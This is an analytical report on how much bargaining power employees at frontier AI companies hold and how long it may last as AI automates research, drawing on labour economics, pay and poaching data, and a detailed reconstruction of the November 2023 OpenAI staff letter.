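# The Bargaining Power of Employees at Leading AI Companies, and How Long It Can Last

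## Who the employees are and why their consent matters

Frontier AI companies, or labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They have so far needed skilled people to do this work, and those people can refuse to do it. In November 2023, for example, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The threat of refusal gives employees some power over the people who run the labs. It is unclear, and important to people outside the labs too, how much power employees have, what they would use it for, and whether it can last once AI systems do most of the research.

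In this report, an employee consents by continuing to do the work on the company's terms, whether out of conviction or because the pay is good. The company depends on that consent even if nobody asks for it.

### The people and their numbers

In this report, "employees" means everyone on the payroll of a frontier AI company, including researchers, engineers, managers, and non-technical staff such as recruiters and in-house lawyers. We exclude contractors, data labellers (who write or grade the examples from which models learn), and the wider technology workforce, including the many Google engineers who work outside DeepMind. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, similarly reserves the term "AI workers" for researchers and engineers in corporate and academic labs, and sets aside data annotators and content moderators while acknowledging that their labour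 often goes unseen and undervalued. Our definition differs in leaving out university researchers and including non-technical staff. We exclude labellers because we guess that a lab can replace one more easily than it can replace a senior researcher, though this doesn't imply that labs could manage without labellers.

The line between employees and controllers is harder to draw at the top, because a research director is an employee who also gives orders. Controllers are those who can direct the company through board seats, voting shares or funding, whether or not they are the largest owners. Anthropic's share structure makes the distinction explicit. Under its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public, the seven co-founders' holding company gets a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes on matters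 that go to stockholders generally. Every other employee gets a class of stock that votes only on certain limited matters. So the co-founders are controllers, and a senior manager with no part in that share is an employee, however large the manager's team.

These companies employ few people by the standards of large industries. OpenAI had roughly 770 employees in November 2023. Anthropic had about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Current totals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are less certain. Press estimates put each in the thousands, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports only a group-wide headcount. At least four in five of Anthropic's employees in September 2026 had joined within the previous 21 months, so most of them were new colleagues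 to one another.

Not all of these employees build models. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) is a study of the company's workforce, conducted on its behalf. Technical teams fell from 61% to 56% of all staff, according to a summary of the study on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026). At 56% of 5,300 people, there are about 3,000 technical employees. The company attributed the fall partly to the ordinary growth of its business departments and partly to coding tools that let non-technical staff write their own software, which also makes the boundary between the two groups less clear. Technical teams are also becoming more senior, with the share of junior employees falling from 21% at the start of 2025 to 14% by the time of the study.

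Anthropic's revenue per employee over the twelve months to September 2026 was $6.6 million, up from $1.4 million a year earlier. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) compares this with $7.2 million at the chipmaker Nvidia, the highest figure among ten large US media and technology firms. Revenue per employee is an average that includes the revenue generated by computers as well as by staff. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure and $3.2 billion on personnel. The average therefore doesn't measure what the company would lose if a particular person, or a particular hundred people, walked out.

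### Bargaining power and related terms

Bargaining power, or leverage, is the ability to hurt the other side by refusing to agree, while withstanding the harm that refusing does to oneself. A team that declines to finish a model before its launch date has bargaining power if the delay hurts the company more than the likely consequences hurt the team. Reis quotes a similar definition of power from the international relations scholar Kenneth Waltz, in which a party has more power the more its effect on others exceeds their effect on it. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, describes leverage as the power to defend favourable arrangements. This also covers the case where nobody is refusing anything, since good terms can persist for years because both sides know what would happen if one of them tried to withdraw them.

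How much a refusal hurts each side depends on that side's fallback, meaning what it gets if there is no agreement. An engineer's fallback might be a job offer from a rival lab, and the company's might be a new hire who needs six months to learn the code. Fallbacks can change without either side doing anything. If the rival stops hiring, the engineer's position weakens immediately. If an AI system learns to do the engineer's job, the company's fallback improves, and the engineer loses bargaining power without getting any worse at the work.

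A constituency is a group with shared interests that decision-makers must take into account because they need something from it. Pensioners are a constituency for a government that needs their votes. The members do not have to be organised, or even think of themselves as a group. Research staff are already a constituency if executives consider how they will react before deciding whether to take a military contract.

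The economist Albert Hirschman used the terms "exit" and "voice" for the two responses open to people in a deteriorating organisation: leaving, or staying and pressing for change. A researcher might resign over a cancelled safety project, which is exit, or stay and circulate a petition to restore it, which is voice. In practice, the possibility of exit strengthens voice, because executives have more reason to read the petition if they think its signatories might otherwise leave.

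Employees can use their bargaining power to raise their pay or to influence the company's conduct, and success in raising pay is poor evidence that they can influence conduct. OpenAI's UK arm had an average of 110 staff in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, or about £2.3 million each, mostly in salaries and share awards, according to Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026). The company clearly wanted to keep these people, but its accounts don't show whether any of them could have stopped it from signing a contract or releasing a model.

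### The worry about institutions that no longer need people

The bargaining power of AI employees is of wider interest because of an argument about why institutions treat people tolerably well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people influence them explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. An implicit influence may matter more. These systems cannot run without human labour and thought, so they have had to keep the people who supply them reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. States needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. The paper cites South Korea and Taiwan as evidence that even autocracies felt this pressure. Investment in education and the rule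 of law there helped prepare the way for democracy two generations later.

AI threatens the implicit channel by offering a substitute for people. Firms that replace workers with cheaper and faster systems outcompete firms that don't, so firms face pressure to replace workers even if no one wishes them harm. US workers have received around 60% of national output as wages for over a century. As that share shrinks, people have less to spend, and producers have less reason to make what people want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits instead of wages also has less reason to represent its citizens. The explicit channel then weakens too. Unions lose leverage once an employer can use AI instead, and socially harmful industries could use AI to do work for which they must now find competent, willing people. Each loss makes the next one harder to resist, since people ordinarily use economic power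 to protect their political power and political power to protect their economic power. All of this can happen without an AI system seizing control or any group of humans planning it.

Kulveit and colleagues allow that the result could look prosperous. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich in absolute terms but make a shrinking share of economic decisions, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to obtain even necessities. They expect the process to be effectively irreversible. Their argument is conceptual, with support from history. One difficulty, which they partly acknowledge, is that nobody has ever seen a large society that did not rely on human work, so nobody can check how much of our institutions' decency comes from that reliance and how much from law, habit or sympathy.

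*Extreme power concentration*, by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, applies similar reasoning to single organisations, and so more directly to the labs. Large undertakings have always required large workforces. It gives as examples the Manhattan Project, which had 130,000 employees at its peak, and Amazon, which has 1.5 million. Their leaders have to persuade all those people that the undertaking is good, or at least acceptable. Leaders with an AI workforce could do without this persuasion. Anthropic's staff is already only about 4% the size of the Manhattan Project's at its peak. 80,000 Hours adds that the organisations with the best AI may replace more and more of their own employees, until very few people direct an enormous amount of work. It treats this only as a serious possibility, since strong competition between labs or slower AI progress could keep power spread out.

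How far one should share the worry depends on what holds institutions together. Leicht describes two opposing views and prefers a third. On the "thin veneer" view, welfare and democracy rest on leverage alone and disappear with it. On the "deep utopia" view, people redistribute because they want to, and will redistribute more as AI makes everyone's needs cheaper to meet. History gives this view some support, since redistribution has grown for centuries, even as mass armies gave way to smaller, more technical ones, which should have reduced ordinary people's leverage. Leicht's own "thick veneer" view is that institutions would persist through inertia and shared norms for some time after full automation, then decay, and that people without leverage could not rebuild them. Leicht cites the US cuts to foreign aid, a small expense for a very rich country, as evidence that generosity is fragile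 where recipients have no leverage. The example is suggestive, but foreigners, unlike citizens, never had a vote in American elections.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and notes that they assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose their influence. But mass job losses could lead to unrest, or to laws that slow the labs down, and employers would then need human work for longer than these scenarios suppose. Leicht also does not expect full automation in the foreseeable future, and discusses it largely because leading developers are planning for it.

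Lab employees build the systems that may reduce everyone else's leverage. The same systems may later reduce their own, but for now their employers still need them.

### The four premises

This suggests a hope that employees could use their consent as a check on the labs for the public's benefit, while the labs still need that consent. Some people hold this hope quite firmly. It rests on four premises.

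1. **The employees are hard to replace.** If many of them refused to work, the company could not restore its research quickly by hiring others, and the delay would cost it something that its controllers care about.
2. **They can act together.** Enough of them could refuse, or credibly threaten to, at the same time and over the same demand, despite differences in role, opinion and personal risk.
3. **They would act for people other than themselves.** They would accept some cost to their pay, shares or careers in order to protect outsiders, such as displaced workers, the people who lose jobs, pay or the chance of being hired because AI does the work.
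4. **Their bargaining power is temporary.** As AI systems take over the work of developing new AI systems, the company's fallback improves until it no longer needs most of these employees' agreement.

The argument is affected differently depending on which premise is false. If employees are easy to replace, a refusal does the company little harm, however united they are. Without joint action, the company faces a series of individual resignations, which it can usually absorb. If only the third premise is false, the employees still have power, but they will use it to improve their own pay and conditions, and the public will benefit only by accident. The fourth premise is unlike the others because the hope would be stronger if it were false, since employees could then serve as a lasting check and nobody would need to hurry. If it is true, anything they secure for other people must still bind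 the company after it has stopped needing them.

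## Where their bargaining power comes from

Belfield (2020), *Activism by the AI Community*, is the first systematic account of AI employees' bargaining power. Belfield examined campaigns between 2013 and 2019 in which researchers and engineers pressed employers and governments, and asked why some had succeeded and whether the community could keep winning. Belfield's "AI community" is wider than the staff of a few labs and includes academics, students and campaigners, but almost all of its members were employees. The paper opens with a 2019 remark by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of DeepMind, who advised researchers to vote with their feet because "there aren't enough researchers to go around".

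### Five factors from the study of strikes

In *The Relative Bargaining Power of Employers and Unions*, Dau-Schmidt and Ellis (2010) used five factors to explain which side can hold out longer in a strike. Belfield applied the same factors to people who mostly had no union, and judged that four of the five favoured them.

| Factor | Why it matters in a dispute | Belfield's verdict in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
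| Product | A firm that can stockpile its goods can sit out a strike | Favours employees: online services need constant upkeep, and firms that sell to the public fear bad publicity |
| Structure of bargaining | A large union can outlast a small employer, and a large employer can outlast a small union | Favours employers: few staff belong to unions, and non-disclosure agreements keep many of them quiet |
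| Production technology | A firm loses little if managers or unskilled replacements can do the work | Favours employees: replacements are hard to find, and a skeleton crew could not carry on |
| Economic conditions | A stoppage costs more when demand is high and spare workers are few | Favours employees: high salaries show that supply falls short of demand |
| Commitment to collective action | A strike fails if enough people cross the picket line | Favours employees: they have been fairly willing to protest and to quit |

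Belfield left two questions open. One was whether the supply of skilled people would catch up with demand. Estimates of the talent pool ranged from about 22,400 to 300,000, probably because the estimators were counting different things. Supply was set to grow, since universities were enrolling more students and governments were funding more doctorates. But demand could grow just as fast if more data and computing power opened up new uses for AI.

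The other question was whether the community would stay cohesive. Its members had gone to the same few conferences for years and shared a sense of responsibility for the technology. A much larger group of newcomers might not adopt the same norms, although university courses on AI ethics could make them more willing to object. Even then, the evidence of commitment was thin. Belfield cites a small UK survey in which 16% of AI workers, compared with 5% of all technology workers, had left a company over a product they thought might harm society. Leaving individually takes conscience and a decent chance of another job, but it doesn't require workers to be able to act together.

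### How the factors stand in 2026

A lab can keep selling access to a finished model while its researchers are on strike, as long as the engineers who keep the computers running still work. The model serves as a stockpile, but one that loses value quickly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, puts the doubling time of AI capabilities at roughly four months. A research stoppage would therefore do a lab little harm in its first week but a great deal by its fourth month, if rivals kept working. Employees are in a strong position if they can hold out that long, or if they stop work just before a launch.

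UK employees of Google DeepMind have voted to unionise, a first for a frontier AI company, according to *AI worker power is near its peak*, an article in the AI newsletter Obsolete. American employees lack unions and also face a legal obstacle. US law denies supervisors the protected right to bargain collectively, and Dau-Schmidt and Ellis explain that regulators and courts have extended this exception to "managerial" and "confidential" employees. As a result, many professionals fall outside the law's protection. A research lead who directs a team could well be one of them.

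Developing AI still requires scarce skills, although Anthropic's model Claude already writes over 90% of the company's code and leads 26% of its AI research and development, according to figures collected by Pistillo and colleagues. Economic conditions also still favour employees, at least the most sought-after ones, whose pay has risen greatly since 2020.

Commitment to collective action looks weaker than it did. Reis observes that resistance among AI workers seems to have lessened in recent years, even as large AI companies have taken on more military work. Belfield's worry about newcomers also seems well founded, since most of Anthropic's employees joined recently. An unnamed source told the news site Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was concerned about recruits coming for the money rather than the mission (*AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, 2026). This account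 is second-hand, and people who came for the money may still object to what their employer does, although they have more to lose by objecting.

### A formula for dividing the gains

The five factors help to predict which side will do better, but not by how much. Economists often use a formula named after the mathematician John Nash. *Wage Determination*, a set of university lecture slides (Kudoh, 2025), applies it to bargaining over wages. Each side has a fallback, and an agreement is worth making only if the two sides can produce more together than their fallbacks add up to. Under Nash's solution, they agree on the split that maximizes the product of their gains over those fallbacks.

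Let V be the value the company and its employees produce together, C the company's fallback and E the employees' fallback. Agreement then adds G = V − E − C. If the employees receive x of that gain, the company receives G − x, and the product x(G − x) is largest when x is half of G. So the employees receive their fallback plus half of what agreement adds:

**employees' share = E + ½ (V − E − C)**

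Suppose the joint value is 100, the company's fallback is 20 and the employees' fallback is 30. Agreement adds 50, which the two sides split equally, so the employees receive 55 and the company 45. If the employees' fallback rises by one point, their share rises by half a point. If the company's fallback rises by one point, the employees' share falls by the same amount.

Employees don't have to take the whole 55 as pay. If dropping a military contract would cost the company 5, they could ask for that and accept pay of 50, which would leave the company with the same 45. In this model, employees can trade some of their pay for influence over the company's conduct. The model assumes that employees bargain as one party and agree on what they want, which may not be true of real employees.

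The equal split is also an assumption. In more general versions, the side that is more patient or less afraid of risk gets more than half of the gain. A more serious problem is deciding what counts as a fallback. Talamàs (2019), in *Nash bargaining with endogenous outside options*, explains the outside option principle, which distinguishes what people live on during a dispute from a job they could take by ending it. If a graduate and an employer can produce one dollar together and nothing alone, they split it evenly. A job offer elsewhere at 40 cents changes nothing, because the graduate would be worse off taking it and the employer knows this. An offer of 60 cents forces the employer to pay 60.

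The principle gives a different answer in the case above. If 30 and 20 are what the two sides could get elsewhere, and neither would have any income during a deadlock, they split the 100 evenly and the employees receive 50. A rival's offer would help them only if it exceeded 50. Talamàs cites some evidence for this version from laboratory experiments and from a 2018 finding by Jäger and colleagues that wages barely responded to sharp increases in unemployment benefits. Skillman (2022), in *The Nash bargaining solution in labor market analysis*, agrees that the usual justifications for Nash's formula don't allow outside jobs to serve as the fallback, but offers another justification for using the formula in market settings. Under this principle, a modest offer from another company may not help lab employees in a negotiation, but a very large one can determine their pay.

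### Scarcity, stoppages and organisation

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright's distinction between two kinds of workers' power helps to explain where the fallbacks come from. *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (Wright, 2000) defines structural power as the power workers have simply because of their place in the economy, and associational power as the power they gain by forming organisations such as unions. *Forces of Labor* (Silver, 2003), a history of labour movements, divides structural power into labour-market power, which comes from scarcity, and workplace power, which comes from the ability to halt work.

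Scarcity affects both fallbacks in the formula, because a researcher with rare skills can get a good job elsewhere and is hard for the company to replace. Silver also counts being able to live without wages as a form of labour-market power. Many lab employees are rich enough to do so, though some of that wealth is in their employer's shares, which gives them a reason to want the company to do well.

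Workers' ability to halt production depends on their position in the production process. Railway workers can stop factories that rely on just-in-time deliveries of parts, even if railway skills are not especially scarce. The early assembly line made craft skills obsolete, but it also allowed a few well-placed workers to stop a whole plant. Mass unions later succeeded in these plants, although many observers had expected the assembly line to end the labour movement.

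The people who can stop a large training run at a lab are often also hard to replace, which was less true of workers on the assembly line. In *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, published by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, a recruiter estimates that about 200 people in all of China can lead large-scale pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. These people know the "recipe", which includes the size of the model, the mix of data and the many things that have already failed. Much of this is never written down. Recruiters have an interest in making their candidates sound rare, but an employer's human resources officer gave a similar picture, describing a 2024 list of a few hundred core researchers worth pursuing. Engineers who keep the training computers running could probably halt work too, but they might be easier to replace.

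Organisation matters because the people who hold structural power may never use it together. If they aren't organised, the company can settle with them one at a time, giving one a raise and another a bigger team. Organising makes them more like the single party in Nash's formula. Belfield's appendix describes such a group as a veto player, meaning a person or group whose agreement is needed for change. When the US government and technology managers wanted more military work on AI, they seem to have believed that only the two of them had to agree, but they turned out to need the employees' agreement too. A veto is most useful for blocking a new project that needs the employees' labour, and much less useful for stopping a system that already runs without them.

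### What pay and poaching show about scarcity

In 2018, AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, according to a New York Times report that Belfield cites. By May 2025, Google DeepMind had offered top researchers $20 million a year, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Google, xAI battle for superstar AI talent, shelling out millions*. Meta offered much more that summer as it assembled a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) described offers that could exceed $100 million for the first year, and cited WIRED for packages of up to $300 million over four years. One researcher, a start-up co-founder, was reportedly offered $250 million over four years, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*.

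These figures can mislead. The trade journalist 钟 (2026) points out in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* that Meta's chief technology officer and some of the people concerned denied stories of $100 million signing bonuses. The denials cover only signing bonuses, so they don't settle how large the total packages were, which may consist largely of shares. TechSpot's *In Silicon Valley's AI war, top researchers now command multi-million dollar paychecks* compares total pay of $500,000 to $2 million for mid-level AI engineers with base salaries of $180,000 to $220,000 for senior software engineers without AI experience, so the true gap in total pay is smaller.

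OpenAI's reaction to Meta's offers suggests, more strongly than the size of any single offer, that its employees are hard to replace. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that executives were "recalibrating" pay in response to Meta, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. The company's stock-based pay had already grown more than fivefold in a year, to $4.4 billion, more than its revenue.

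Senior AI staff kept changing employers in 2026. Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she had co-founded, and reportedly returned to OpenAI (Axios, 2026). More than 100 senior engineers and executives also left China's leading internet firms that year, where pay for elite specialists reached 20 million yuan, or about $2.8 million, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Nearly 70 of them came from the team that builds ByteDance's main models, and about 30 of those went to its competitor Tencent.

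High pay alone is ambiguous evidence of scarcity. In Nash's formula, employees' pay also rises with the joint value, so some of the increase may only reflect how much investors now think AI companies are worth. Poaching is more direct evidence, since a rival's offer is itself a fallback. It also shows that fallbacks differ between labs. A February 2026 analysis by the data company SignalFire found that OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to move to Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to move to OpenAI. OpenAI's managers therefore have good reason to take threats to leave seriously. Anthropic's managers may have less reason to, either because their staff are happier or because the company's shares have been worth staying for.

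Poaching can also reduce the scarcity that causes it, because researchers take their knowledge of a company's methods with them when they move. 华尔街见闻 compares this to a chef changing restaurants, after which the secret dish appears on other menus. The first person to leave with a valuable method can command very high pay, but the tenth may not unless the methods keep changing. Some researchers already think their high pay won't last, and Axios reports that they expect AI to take over more of their work.

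### Individual stars and the wider staff

A $250 million offer to one person is poor evidence that a company would struggle to replace a typical engineer. A star's power comes mainly from the ability to leave, and a star who leaves usually joins a rival. That hurts the first company and helps the second, but changes the industry as a whole very little. Hassabis's advice to vote with one's feet works best when some employers behave better than others, and does little about a practice they all share.

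Stars can still help their colleagues. According to Axios, frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle the people who remain, so a company might make concessions to keep one person and avoid losing a team. But it can also meet a star's demands privately, with money or more computing power, without offering anything to everyone else. *Researchers United?*, a Brookings commentary, questions the common assumption that the power to shape AI's effects lies overwhelmingly with those at the top. That assumption is wrong only if researchers act on the same demand. Otherwise a chief executive deals with them individually, and most of them need the job more than the company needs them.

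Employees' bargaining power also depends on the type of work they do. Capabilities researchers make models better at tasks such as writing code, while safety researchers test models for dangerous behaviour and try to make them act as their developers intend. The two kinds of work overlap, since a model that follows instructions reliably is also a better product. But if capabilities researchers stop work, the next model is late, whereas if safety researchers stop, it might come out sooner because there are fewer tests to wait for. A stoppage by safety researchers hurts the company mainly when customers, regulators or the company's own rules require those tests.

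Some safety staff have formal authority. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the people who still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, include safety committees and responsible scaling officers, who oversee a lab's safety policy. But this authority comes with the position, and the people who control the company can usually change who holds it or what it covers. People in the field disagree about how much leverage remains. The discussion of *AI safety has 12 months left*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes both a claim that safety researchers already have no leverage and a flat denial of that claim.

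Safety researchers can also influence decisions when decision-makers trust their expertise. Belfield uses the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts whom decision-makers listen to because of their knowledge, and cites the scientists and strategists who helped bring about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Such influence requires no threat, but it works only if someone is willing to listen, and Belfield expected it to shrink as AI became a more familiar and more political subject. If that is right, safety researchers probably gain most of their bargaining power by persuading capabilities researchers to refuse alongside them.

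### Whether computing power is scarcer than talent

All of this assumes that people are a scarce input. Computing power may be scarcer, in which case a company with enough chips could always attract new researchers, and those who left would find little to do. Anthropic spends far more on computing than on its staff. Axios also found that access to computing power is one of the things top researchers say they care about when choosing an employer.

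Employees' bargaining power depends on how much the company would lose if they withdrew their work, not simply on how much it spends on them. Airlines spend far more on aircraft and fuel than on pilots, but pilots can still ground the fleet. A single full training experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan or even more than 100 million, according to 华尔街见闻, so one wrong decision about method can waste more than several researchers earn in a year. As computing budgets grow, good judgement about how to spend them becomes more valuable.

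Meta's hiring campaign is the closest thing to a test. Meta could already afford enormous quantities of chips, yet it still offered a few dozen people some of the highest pay packages ever reported. Several of those recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. The campaign suggests that money and chips were not enough to build a leading lab quickly, though Meta may have overpaid the recruits.

A research strike would also be more expensive because it would leave some computers idle. Anthropic spent about $49 million a day on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Much of that went to answering customers' requests, which could continue for a while without researchers, so a strike would waste only part of it. But the company would still have to pay for chips it had committed to, even if no one was there to plan experiments on them.

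The need for computing power does weaken employees by limiting their choice of other employers. Only about a dozen companies in China can still sustain heavy spending on pre-training, according to a recruiter cited by ChinaTechNews. A researcher who falls out with one well-equipped lab can go to another, and rivalry between the labs keeps that option strong. But a researcher who objects to something all these labs do has much worse options, because a university or small start-up can rarely offer enough computing power to do the same work.

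## The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff came close to acting as a single party, as Nash's bargaining formula assumes, when almost all of them threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive. He was back within two days of their letter.

Much of the detail became public through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competing lab. He accused Altman of betraying the organisation's charitable purpose. When the case went to trial in the spring of 2026, witnesses were recalling events two and a half years old, and some had large shareholdings or old quarrels, so the text messages that lawyers put in evidence are a better guide to what people thought at the time.

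### Five days in November

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and its duty was to the mission of developing AI for the benefit of humanity. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on it. Four directors had come to distrust Altman: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever confirmed in testimony that he had written a memo describing a "consistent pattern of lying" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, one of the board's complaints was that Altman had told directors that a safety committee had approved three changes to the GPT-4 model when it had approved only one.

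On Thursday 16 November the four directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). They told Altman at noon on Friday and published a short statement that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board. GeekWire, a technology news site that examined more than 200 court documents, reported that Microsoft's leaders learned of the decision 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. By Friday night Brockman, head of research Jakub Pachocki and a handful of other researchers had resigned.

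Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and other investors spent the weekend trying to get Altman and Brockman rehired. By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could employ the two men and anyone who followed them. On Sunday Murati told a director that she planned to bring them back, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. The directors instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft.

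That night Altman texted Murati to ask whether it was time to send the board a letter from employees. She replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". The letter still became public on Monday morning, with Murati as its first signatory. Sutskever also signed, and apologised publicly for his part in the dismissal.

On Monday the three remaining directors were still prepared to find out whether employees would really quit, according to a person with direct knowledge of the talks, cited in The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. On Tuesday, Altman negotiated with the board while discussing possible directors by text with Microsoft's executives. That night OpenAI announced his return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and the economist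 Larry Summers.

### The demands and the count

The signatories called for all the current directors to resign, the board to appoint two new lead independent directors, and the company to reinstate Altman and Brockman. They suggested Taylor and Will Hurd, a former congressman, as the new directors. If these demands were not met, they wrote, they might resign and join the Microsoft subsidiary, where Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Signing the letter did not itself amount to giving notice, and its wording, which Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reproduces, is less firm than most summaries of it. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and, two sentences later, that they "will take this step imminently."

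The staff got most of what they asked for. Altman returned, though without a seat on the new three-person board, and he accepted that Taylor would supervise an investigation into his dismissal. D'Angelo, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, remained on the board that oversaw him.

Reported signature counts differ, mostly because people kept signing throughout Monday. The Decoder (2023) recorded two counts that employees posted during the day, and other outlets relied on a journalist's post or unnamed sources.

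| Count | Staff total given | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 505 | 700 | The journalist Kara Swisher on Monday morning, in Engadget |
| About 650 | 770 | Lilian Weng, an OpenAI employee, in The Decoder |
| More than 700 | About 770 | Bloomberg on Monday afternoon, in Engadget |
| 730 | 770 | Will Depue, an OpenAI employee, in an update by The Decoder |
| 747 | 770 | People with direct knowledge, for the end of Monday, in The Irish Times |
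| More than 750 | Not given | Field, writing in 2026 |

The early figure of 700 for the whole staff was probably a rough estimate. Out of 770 employees, the first 505 signatories were about two-thirds of the company, and 747 were 97%. Only 23 people had not signed by then, and some of them may have been on holiday or asleep.

### Why the threat was credible

A threat to resign is credible if the employee would lose little by leaving. Microsoft's offer greatly reduced that loss. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated it would cost roughly $25 billion to absorb the team, enough to match employees' pay and unvested equity (shares promised to them but not yet earned). At the trial he acknowledged offering up to $29 billion, according to Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*. Spread evenly over 770 people, $25 billion is about $32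 million each, although founders and early researchers would presumably have received much more than recent recruits.

The offer also solved a coordination problem. Employees who resign in protest usually have to worry that their colleagues will stay behind or scatter to different companies. Microsoft had promised everyone a place under the same leader, so recruiters and lawyers could go as well as researchers. Microsoft already had a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology, so the team would not have had to start from nothing.

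In Nash's formula, the offer raised the employees' fallback and lowered the company's. OpenAI's board already risked being left with a depleted company, and the offer added the risk of a well-funded competitor that employed its former staff. Customers had already begun to hedge, and more than 100 of them contacted Anthropic, according to a report by The Information that The Decoder relayed.

The directors could legally choose a chief executive but had no way of replacing the workforce, though they did look for one. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said that they had discussed a merger that weekend in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He said the talks ended very quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles, which he could not identify. Microsoft might well have been able to stop a merger anyway, because a 2019 OpenAI memo cited by GeekWire gave it approval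 rights over mergers and other major decisions.

The threat to destroy the company could have been useless, because some of the directors may have been willing to let that happen. During the crisis, executives told them that OpenAI would collapse without Altman and that this would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent with the mission. A director who thought OpenAI was becoming dangerous could prefer that it collapse rather than continue in a form the board could not oversee.

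Microsoft's offer also changed that choice. If the staff moved there, they would continue much the same work at a company over which the nonprofit had no authority. Nobody has testified that this argument persuaded the directors, but it is hard to see how a move to Microsoft would have served the mission better than taking Altman back with some conditions.

Perhaps most of the employees who threatened to leave for Microsoft would not have gone. A former employee later described the threat as "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", in a Business Insider report relayed by DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. Employees thought Microsoft was slow and bureaucratic. Some also doubted that it would match their pay, which it had promised only verbally, according to Best of AI, a site that summarises technology news. Microsoft's own staff, who had been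 through layoffs and a salary freeze, were angry about the offer.

But the directors could not know how many people were bluffing, and the threat was serious even if many were. If only a third of the staff had left, OpenAI would have lost about 250 people, probably including many of those its competitors most wanted.

### Why people signed

Some employees would have followed Altman whatever the terms. Pachocki and others resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had made any public offer. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign. On Saturday night, according to SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI’s Core Team*, most of the staff publicly declared their support for Altman, many by posting a heart.

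Loyalty explains the most senior signatures less well. Murati had given Sutskever much of the evidence in his memo, and Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman. He testified that he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed. He also had a large financial stake in it, which WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial. However, he said in 2025 that he had not been worried about losing his equity that weekend.

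Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, gave another reason at the trial. She signed because she feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety, according to SarkariForms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a reprint of a Business Insider report. The prospect of moving to Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave credible, but Campbell wanted to avoid that move. Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness against Altman, so she had no obvious motive to make her support for him sound more principled than it was, though she might have wanted to distance herself from that support.

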